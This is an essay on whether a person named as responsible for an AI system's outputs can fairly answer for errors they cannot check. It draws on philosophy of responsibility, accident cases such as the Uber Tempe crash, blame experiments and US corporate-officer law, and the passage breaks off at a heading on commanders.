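# Can a named person answer for AI outputs they cannot check?

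## What it means to answer for an output and to check one

A named officer is an individual whom a law, a regulator or an employer designates to answer for what a system produces. Ships have captains and newspapers have editors partly so that there is one person to ask when something goes wrong. AI strains this arrangement because it can produce decisions, reports and computer code faster than anyone can read them, sometimes in fields the officer never studied. Lawmakers still rely on human supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people able to detect and address anomalies oversee high-risk systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) observes that such provisions presuppose reviewers who can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a person who can't do this can answer for the outputs or only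 takes the blame for them.

Suppose a benefits officer works an eight-hour day. An AI system reads the applications, works out what each claimant is due and drafts the decision letters. Nothing goes out until she approves it, and every letter carries her name. The system sends her 500 decisions a day, which leaves her about 58 seconds for each if she never takes a break. One per cent of the decisions are wrong, so five people a day get a wrong decision, and she does not know who they are.

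### Answering, deserving blame and bearing the consequences

Suppose one of the five is a man whose letter refuses him housing support he was due. He finds out and asks who is responsible. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four of the word's meanings with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain's job was to keep his passengers safe (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night and so lost the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors found him sane enough to control his conduct (capacity-responsibility), and the courts held him to account for the loss (liability-responsibility).

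The benefits officer plainly has the role. Her approval was one cause of the refusal, and she has a normal adult's capacity to understand and follow rules. These facts don't settle whether the man may blame her, whether a court may fine her, or even whether her employer should have given her the role in that form. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply Hart's scheme to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* and argue that a role should be practically achievable, given the person's capabilities and the support available. Their example of a role that fails this test is that of a driver who must take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. A duty to verify 500 decisions a day may well fail it too, though the officer would still have that duty until somebody changed it.

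Answering for an output can mean being answerable, culpable or liable for it. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what one did. Culpability is deserving blame, which usually requires that a person could have known and could have acted otherwise. Liability is bearing a legal consequence, such as a penalty or damages, with or without fault.

Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) draws a similar line between answerability and accountability. His third category, attributability, concerns what an action shows about someone's character. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that a person is answerable when others can reasonably ask why she did one thing instead of another, and accountable when anger at her is fitting because of how little regard she showed. The officer could have held the letter back,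 so the man can fairly ask why she approved it. His anger fits if she approved it without caring what happened to him, but fits badly if she spent her 58 seconds on it and the file looked in order. Shoemaker's own examples of one without the other involve people with impaired empathy or judgement. The officer has neither impairment, but her working conditions can leave her answerable without being accountable.

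The legal philosopher R. A. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) examines how someone gets from owing an answer to deserving blame. A driver who runs into a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation straight away, and blame depends on what the driver then says. The driver can avert blame by explaining that a boy ran into the road, or that the steering failed on a properly maintained car, but either reply still concedes that the driver did the damage and had to answer for it. Similarly, the officer must answer for the output but avoids blame if the system relied on a false wage return and nothing in the file hinted that it was false. Duff also points out that a driver who never had the car checked cannot use the failed steering as an excuse. Much the same applies to an officer who never asked how often the system goes wrong.

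Someone can be liable without being to blame. In English law, it is an offence to let polluting matter into controlled waters, even if the person had no way of knowing. Duff thinks this is unjust. Liability without blame is more ordinary in private law. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) gives the example of an insurer who pays for storm damage although nobody did wrong. If a statute fined the officer for every wrong letter, she would owe five fines a day however carefully she worked, and the state could collect them without asking her for an explanation. Conversely, if she approves the last hundred letters unread so she can leave early, and all hundred happen to be right, she deserves blame but no claimant has anything to sue her for.

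Legislators could take a middle course like that of Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, under which a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food commits an offence but can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Duff describes this as strict answerability without strict liability. A similar law would require the officer to account for each wrong letter, but would clear her if she had taken reasonable steps to prevent the error, meaning whatever one could fairly expect of her.

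Some philosophers reject the division. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that what Shoemaker calls accountability is answerability where someone has broken an obligation to others. For the officer, this changes the labels more than the substance, because Smith agrees that a person can rightly be asked "why?" without having done wrong. Smith also holds people answerable for much of what they fail to notice, because it generally reflects what they think matters, but the officer may miss something in 58 seconds only because she lacks time.

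Gardner treats responsibility at its most basic as the ability to give a justification or an excuse, good or bad. The officer can explain why she approved the letter: the file looked complete, she had under a minute, and the system is right 99 times in 100. But she cannot explain why the man was not entitled to support, except by repeating the system's reasons. How much that matters depends on who is asking. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor must justify conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. An auditor might accept the officer's reasons for approving the letter, but a tribunal hearing the man's appeal would want the reasons for the refusal.

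### Checking the output and checking the process

Chaturvedi and colleagues also argue that answerability presupposes detection, since nobody can explain or correct an error they cannot identify. That is a little too strong, because the man found the error himself and the officer now has to answer for it. But it is true of errors that no claimant notices, and whether she can answer for those depends entirely on what she is able to check.

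She can check in two ways. In an output check, she finds out whether a particular decision is correct by reading the man's application, payslips and tenancy agreement, working out the award herself and comparing the results. In a process check, she examines the system that produces the decisions, including how its makers tested it, which kinds of claim it handles badly, who monitors it in use and how often it errs.

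She could learn from a process check that one decision in a hundred is wrong and that the mistakes cluster among the self-employed, but not whether this man's letter is one of them. An output check would show whether his letter is wrong, but it would be almost no help in judging next week's letters. Process checks also go out of date. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that suppliers change their models after release and that the organisations using them change the data and instructions around them, so the system an inspector examined may not be the one running a week later.

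The officer's own reviewing is part of the process, but her approval record is a poor guide to how well she does it. A perfect reviewer would approve 495 of the day's 500 letters and send back five, while someone who read nothing would approve all 500. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a high share of unchanged approvals can come from a strong model or from a review that is only a formality, and that organisations should not confuse the two. One measure they suggest is the detection rate for seeded errors, which is the share of deliberately planted mistakes that the reviewer recognises.

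### Four causes of a verification gap

The verification gap is the difference between what the officer has to approve and what she can check. It has four common causes, and hiring helps with some much more than others.

The most obvious reason a person cannot check outputs is that there are too many of them. Naito's condition for real review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. If a proper check of a benefit decision takes ten minutes, 500 decisions need 5,000 minutes. An officer with 480 minutes can check fewer than one in ten, while eleven officers could check them all. Adding staff solves this problem as long as the volume doesn't grow. Naito shows that if the load compounds while capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, the load always exceeds capacity eventually. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling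 an otherwise constant staff delays that point by 2.6 years.

Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit as much as they like. Patents are one such field. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in November, and no office hires at that rate. A benefits office has a limited number of claimants, so hiring might keep up there.

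Software companies already face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company whose managers ordered programmers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer doubled, and most of the extra reviews ended in approval without comment. The company later began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could only reverse mistakes that somebody noticed.

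A second set of figures suggests that the trouble lies in how much each person produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. AI-assisted changes typically got less human review than other changes, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the share of changes that another human formally reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30%.

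An officer can have too little time for each output without having too many outputs, and the reverse is also possible. The officer might receive only twenty decisions a day and still have a minute for each, because they all arrive just before the payment run. Naito cites evidence from patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less often valid, presumably because they have less time rather than less skill. Extra staff help here only if each case gets more time, and a manager can hire ten people and keep the 58-second target. Some checks also can't be sped up by adding staff. If an employer takes three days to confirm a claimant's wages, a second officer will not make the reply come sooner.

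Other outputs are beyond the reviewer's skill to check. One of the 500 applicants is a sole trader with accounts in three currencies, and the officer could spend the afternoon on those accounts without being able to tell whether the system read them correctly. Ten more officers with the same training would not help, but one accountant might be enough. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, distinguish this problem from a shortage of time. They write that a claim an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days or be beyond someone from another field, and that an output's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. They would send such work to a suitable reviewer and hold everything that depends on it until the review is done. This does not work when no available specialist can judge the output either.

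The last cause is that the reviewer cannot see the relevant facts. The system's summary lists a claimant as living with her partner, but he moved out in March and nothing in the file records it. However many officers read that file, they would all approve the same mistake. A phone call to the claimant or access to the original records would help, along with a trace of where the system got its information. Kasneci and Kasneci include missing evidence, time and expertise in their account of "fictional human oversight". They also include missing authority, which matters later in the process, because an officer may find the error but have no power to stop the letter.

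### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views about someone in the officer's position. The first is that naming her without giving her the power to check only makes her absorb blame, as what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The second is that people can answer for work they never checked, so long as they answer for how they arranged it. The third comes from supporters of scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. They expect AI to help her check far more than she could alone. The fourth is that the organisation should answer instead of any individual in it.

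They disagree about whether it is fair to blame her for an error she had no real chance of finding, or whether her fault, if any, lies in accepting the job on those terms. They also disagree about whether a sound process check can replace the output checks she has no time to make. An AI checking tool could help if it narrows the gap between what she answers for and what she can check, but Naito objects that it gives her a second system she cannot verify. It is also unclear whether putting her name on the letter makes anyone more careful if the organisation would pay the fine anyway.

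## The view that a name without the power to check only absorbs blame

Critics of arrangements like the benefits officer's start from the two usual conditions of culpability, control and knowledge. The officer can't tell which letters are wrong, so she neither knows about the errors nor controls them. The critics conclude that it is unfair to blame her when a man loses his housing support because of one, and that blaming her fixes nothing, because the fault in the system will still be there when somebody else takes over her job.

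### How much control and knowledge blame requires

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) sets out three conditions for being responsible for an outcome. The person must have had control over her action, the action must have caused the outcome, and she must have believed that she could have avoided responsibility for it by acting differently. The officer meets the first two fairly easily, since nobody forced her to approve the letter and it could not have gone out without her. The third is harder to apply because, as the paper acknowledges, it defines responsibility in terms of itself. Whether she meets it depends largely on which alternative actions count.

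She could have approved nothing, which would have stopped all five errors but also 495 correct decisions that people were waiting for. She could also have properly checked the 48 letters a day she has time for, which would include about one wrong letter every two days on average. But she could not have picked out the wrong letters and stopped only those. So the claim that she has no control is too strong, although the control she has is a poor match for what people blame her for.

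The excuse of ignorance needs similar care, because someone can be to blame for not knowing, like Duff's driver who never had the car checked. The excuse works best for an officer who asked how often the system makes mistakes, told her manager that she couldn't review 500 letters a day, and got no extra time. It is much weaker for one who noticed the problem and kept quiet because approving letters was easy.

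### Whether a machine's errors can be nobody's fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias took the argument further in 2004, writing about machines that learn, so that neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes the resulting definition of a responsibility gap as a situation where our usual ways of assigning responsibility offend our sense of justice because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". If Matthias is right, moving the blame from the officer to the programmer would not help, because the programmer could not have foreseen the refusal either.

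*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) with dividing the problem into four gaps, all of which could occur at the benefits office. A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame for the refusal. A moral accountability gap exists if the officer can't explain her own decision because the reasons lie inside the system, and a public accountability gap exists if the agency can't explain to citizens how it decides claims. An active responsibility gap exists if the people who build and run the system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A system that gave intelligible reasons would help with both accountability gaps, but the man might still have nobody to blame.

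Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is any special responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to some human's conduct, that person is responsible. If we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and the demand for a culprit is mistaken, as it would be after a lightning strike. In the benefits office, it seems possible to trace the harm, since a manager chose to send one person 500 letters a day. Even if everyone had behaved well, the agency would still owe the man his housing support and an explanation.

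*Mele's Digital Zygote* replies that opaque networks make it hard to ensure that developers answer only for harm their networks caused. It adds that debugging a faulty network does not reduce the risk that developers will release unsafe products. Both are serious practical problems, but they suggest that someone is responsible, even if that person is hard to find.

Peter Königs (2022) doubts that gaps would matter much even if they existed, and asks those who worry about them to say exactly when one occurs and what harm it does. *Find the Gap* raises a broader doubt. We routinely hold people responsible for what they do with incomplete knowledge and control. If any shortfall in either cancelled responsibility, hardly anybody would be responsible for anything. This counts more against Matthias's general claim than against the officer's complaint, because her shortfall is extreme and her employer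 created it.

### Moral crumple zones

In practice, somebody usually gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system, though they may have had little control over it. This can happen by accident as well as by design, partly because early news coverage tends to focus on whoever was at the controls.

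One of her two main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's main cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and a valve opened to release pressure, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no instrument that directly measured how much was left, so they judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off backup pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

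Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline that blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make things worse, but they were acting on a misleading reading, in a plant that managers had kept running for weeks despite repeated trouble with the pipe. They were a little like an officer whose file leaves out that a claimant's partner has moved away, and more conscientious people would probably have made the same mistake.

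The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009, is a harder case. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which needs that measurement, left the pilots in control. The Airbus also switched to a mode called Alternate Law, in which the computer no longer prevents a pilot from stalling it. One of the pilots pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. A stall begins when the wing meets the air at an angle of about 10 degrees, and the angle eventually reached 41. At that angle the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

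Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but she objects to the position they were in. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, and the controls did not let one pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. US certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. When the handover itself is the problem, an investigator who applies those standards can fault only the pilot.

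Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that a dose had not gone through when it had, so technicians gave it again. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. The benefits officer can't tell which letters are wrong either, but her job is to catch mistakes, which makes her easier to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse in the same position, who supervises a medical chatbot and takes the blame for not catching its mistake when it recommends a medicine the patient shouldn't have.

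### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in its 2019 final report that the car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unidentified object and a bicycle, switching back and forth, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before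 the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and the car sounded a warning with 0.2 seconds left.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an assessment that the Volvo system would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg.

The safety driver had been looking down, and police concluded that she was streaming a television show on her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers and failure to guard against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

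Days after the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. But a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, as Avery notes in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, a law journal article on how people assign fault after such accidents. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, suspended its road tests for nine months and agreed in 2020 to sell its self-driving division.

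The Tempe crash is probably the best-known example of a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't fit this view neatly. The driver could have checked the road by looking up, unlike an officer who cannot check at all. Still, she alone faced criminal charges, which is hard to defend because people at Uber had switched off the braking that might have made up for her lapse. Uber did address the real cause by keeping the Volvo's braking on in later tests and dropping the one-second delay. It made those changes before the indictment, so the threat of punishing the driver doesn't explain them.

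### Whom people blame in experiments

A few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Avery calls this evidence anecdotal and tested the idea on Americans eligible for jury service. Thirty participants read sixteen reports of crashes in which a self-driving car had told its human driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and it hardly changed when the alternative to the driver was the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that made it (15.4).

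Some of these ratings seem reasonable, because in some reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash. But other drivers had been in control for only moments, or had rarely driven the car themselves, and the average rating was below 28 for every report.

Another experiment, with 130 participants, is closer to office work. An AI adviser recommended bail of $40,000 in a case that would normally call for about $5,000, and the judge followed the advice. The defendant spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Participants blamed the judge more than the AI, with an average of 37.6 on the same kind of scale. When the adviser was a human expert, the average was 46.8, which is not reliably different from an even split. Avery calls the difference "fumble bias" and suggests that people look for the nearest party capable of moral choice. Participants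 rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100 and the AI's at 18.

The bias may be fairly easy to correct. In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research on how handovers disadvantage the person who takes over, and they averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. But they had read outright that handovers set people up to fail, so they may have guessed which answer was expected. The bail story also stated that the judge was ultimately responsible, which would push anyone towards blaming the judge, whoever the adviser was.

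Larger studies had similar results. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about cars with two drivers, one of whom was supposed to correct the other's mistakes. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. But when the main driver erred and the backup failed to step in, as when the officer approves a wrong letter, a machine main driver scored 68 out of 100 for blame if its backup was another machine and 57 if its backup was a human, although it had done the same thing in both cases. The effect did not appear in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

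*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* seems to conflict with this view. It reports that 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for crashes, but the participants judged only one driver at a time. People seem quite willing to blame a machine when it is the only one they can blame, and less willing when a human can share the blame.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether people excuse those who lacked control. Its 250 participants each got one of five versions of a story in which an automated car suddenly asks its driver to take over, then crashes. The driver was either attentive or distracted, briefly or for longer, by choice or through mind-wandering. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they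 did not blame the driver any less. On a 100-point scale, they gave the car and its manufacturer roughly 55 to 65 points less blame than the driver. Distraction is an imperfect stand-in for being unable to check, because a driver who chooses to read the news is arguably to blame for being unprepared. But participants blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much, and this happens to most people who watch a machine for long enough.

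In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human and had reason to shift the blame. They saw the AI as less free to act on its own, which the researchers think explains the result. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but they found the effect in all four.

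An AI system can't be a defendant in court. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 199 mock jurors. When jurors could assign fault to the AI itself, about 36% gave it some. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed the AI, its user and the victim. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim.

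That figure is based on the assumption that the company should absorb the AI's whole share. If it is acceptable for everyone's share to grow in proportion, the user or victim took on extra fault in only 27% of cases. Either way, some jurors shifted some of the fault to the injured person. People might likewise ask the man who lost his housing support whether he had filled in the form properly.

These experiments support Elish's account of how people assign blame. They don't establish that the people blamed were innocent, and most of the experiments concern strangers in short stories, without the lawyers and expert witnesses who would explain a real accident.

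### Rules that put a human in the way

If observers blame the nearest human so readily, a law that requires a human near every decision may give them someone to blame. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Based on experiments on error detection, Green concludes that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect. Green's more original argument is that officials and the public feel safer about a flawed system because somebody is supposed to be watching it, so they approve systems they would otherwise have rejected.

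In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but allowed judges to consult it so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. If the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion hasn't removed the court's doubts about its accuracy. A court that distrusts a tool should demand a better one or keep it out of the courtroom.

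Oversight can also give an organisation two incompatible defences. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when people objected, it called the algorithm a mere second opinion for its staff. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, though the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green grants that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put the system into use.

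It is hard to say how often this happens. The cases show organisations using human oversight as a defence, but nobody has measured how many would have dropped a bad system if no rule had allowed them to use it with a person overseeing it. Some would probably have run it with no human at all, which Green does not want either. Green would require an agency to justify the system in writing, with evidence that any human review works, and to win public approval before using it.

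### Nobody, or the wrong person

In most of these cases, somebody had more control than the person who took the blame. The managers at Three Mile Island could have shut the reactor down and dealt with the pipe. Uber's engineers could have left the Volvo's brakes alone, and Detroit's police chief could have declined to use a system that was nearly always wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* distinguishes two ways to deny that a responsibility gap exists. One is to say that there is no responsibility to assign, and the other is to say that ordinary methods will trace it to whoever bears it. The accidents mostly fit the second view, with a responsible person whom people overlooked, and give little support to Matthias's claim that there is no such person to find.

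The benefits office looks similar. Its manager could not have known that this man's letter would be wrong. But the manager decided how many letters one officer would get, and could easily have found out how often the system made mistakes and that the officer had too little time to catch them. That is enough control and knowledge to make the manager a candidate for blame for the number of mistakes, if not for this one. If the manager had tested the system thoroughly and allowed ten minutes for each letter, and an occasional mistake had still got through, it would be reasonable to conclude that nobody deserved blame.

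The argument also covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is only about culpability, so the officer may still be answerable or liable. It also doesn't rule out blaming her for having agreed to put her name to 500 letters a day, knowing that she couldn't check them. How much she is to blame for that depends partly on what she knew when she took the job and whether she could have refused without losing it.

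## The view that people can answer for work they never checked

Defenders of the named officer reply that people have long answered for work they could not inspect. A government minister doesn't read every letter that goes out in her name, a general can't watch every soldier, and the president of a supermarket chain doesn't inspect every warehouse. They answer for the work because their role gives them power over how others do it. They can decide who does it and how quickly, pay for checks, and stop it when it goes wrong. If people could answer only for work they had checked, nobody could answer for anything that took more than a few people. The man who lost his housing support would find that each clerk had done a small part of the job properly and that nobody answered for the decision.

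Hart's sea captain had a role of this kind. He had a duty to keep the passengers safe and, as captain, he also commanded the crew. The argument depends on both. The benefits officer has the duty, but she can't reduce the number of letters, buy a different system or switch this one off. Her manager can at least reduce the number of letters, and the head of the agency can probably do all three. So the view is most convincing when applied to people higher up in the organisation, who check even fewer letters than she does.

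The head of the agency could fairly clearly answer for arranging the work badly, since that is an ordinary kind of fault. It is harder to see how she could answer for the wrong letter itself if she arranged everything well.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The philosopher David Enoch offers a way to make sense of this in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would feel worse about it than any bystander, and that we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily. He called this feeling agent-regret and used it to argue that luck affects how we should judge people. Enoch agrees that the feeling is appropriate but rejects Williams's conclusion about luck. He argues that the driver is not responsible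 for the death but can take responsibility for it.

Enoch describes this as a power people have to make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for something they would not otherwise be responsible for. His examples include the actions of their child or their country, and consequences of their own actions that they neither intended nor foresaw. He also thinks people sometimes have a duty to use this power. If the head of the benefits agency told the man that the computer had refused him and that it had nothing to do with her, she would be a little like a driver who shrugged off the accident. She could instead tell him that her agency had made a mistake and that she would put it right, without pretending she could have spotted it.

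Goetze's *Moral Entanglement* (2021) separates three meanings of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A parent who is not to blame for what their child did still seems to owe the neighbours something. The agency's head can likewise take on an obligation to the man and fulfil it by paying him, while denying fault. The benefits officer can apologise, but she can't do much more if only her manager can reopen a claim.

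Enoch's account is also a poor justification for naming her in the first place. A person takes responsibility through her own will, but an employer who prints her name on a letter assigns her that responsibility, unless she knowingly and freely accepted it with the job.

### Executives and contaminated food

The law has gone further and punished people for things they did not know about. The best-known American example is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which applies to executives whose companies sell unsafe food or drugs.

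Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repacked them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of mislabelled drugs and one of adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It held that the offence required no awareness of wrongdoing, only a "responsible share" in the business that led to it. Justice Frankfurter admitted that this could be hard on individuals, but wrote that Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who at least had an opportunity to find out about the danger, rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". Benefit claimants are similarly helpless,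 because they cannot test the system that decides their claims, while the agency can.

Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal. He accepted that Dotterweich might be responsible to his company and its shareholders for mismanagement. But he thought a court should not convict a man for something he neither did nor knew about unless Congress had plainly required it.

The Act also exempted dealers from the penalties if they had received the goods in good faith with a signed guarantee from the supplier that the goods were sound. Organisations that buy AI systems might want a similar exemption.

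The later case of John Park shows what the doctrine demands of someone who runs a very large organisation. Park was president of Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent twelve days in the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings beside bales of Jello, one of which had a hole chewed in it. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner but some of the food was still contaminated.

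Acme pleaded guilty, but Park contested the charges. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and didn't think he could have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. It held that an executive with authority over the conditions has a duty to seek out and correct violations, and above all to set up measures that prevent them.

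The Court did recognise a defence. The Act does not require what is "objectively impossible", so an executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court also doubted that the size of the company would have helped Park, since he might still have been able to keep mice out of 16 warehouses even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops.

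Park could reasonably offer his reliance on competent staff as an excuse until the Philadelphia letter arrived. Largely the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities, so the letter had warned him that his system of delegation did not work. Similarly, once a benefits manager learns that the AI system often makes mistakes about self-employed claimants, she can no longer excuse the next such mistake by saying that the system is right 99 times in 100.

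Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed that executives should be liable for carelessness but objected that the trial judge had not told the jury this. The judge had instead asked it to decide whether Park had "a responsible relation to the situation". Stewart thought this amounted to telling the jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. Employers create much the same problem when they describe someone as "responsible for the AI system" without listing her powers and duties.

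A $50 fine is easier to defend than a prison sentence like the ones Jack and Peter DeCoster received. Jack owned an Iowa egg company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and the prosecution accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. A judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

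In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. The majority said the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to act when they knew or should have known about the risk, not for what their employees had done. Tests of the barns and hens had come back positive increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. In the terms used here, a process check kept showing a problem, and the DeCosters responded with almost no output checks. They cleaned the barns and gave the hens a second vaccine, but they kept selling the eggs.

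Judge Gruender agreed with the result but wrote separately that *Park* allows a conviction only if the executive was negligent. Judge Beam dissented. He thought it unconstitutional to imprison people who did not know about the contamination, and noted that no rule required the company to test its eggs before July 2010. If Gruender is right, the doctrine is less of an exception to the usual conditions of blame than it first appears, because an executive who did not know about the contamination can be convicted only if he had good reason to look for it and the power to do so.

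If the benefits officer had reported the problem and could not change her workload, the doctrine would let her argue that she was powerless. Her manager would find that argument much harder to make. Neither could have found every wrong letter, but the manager could have sent all self-employed claims to someone with time to read them.

### Commanders and their troops

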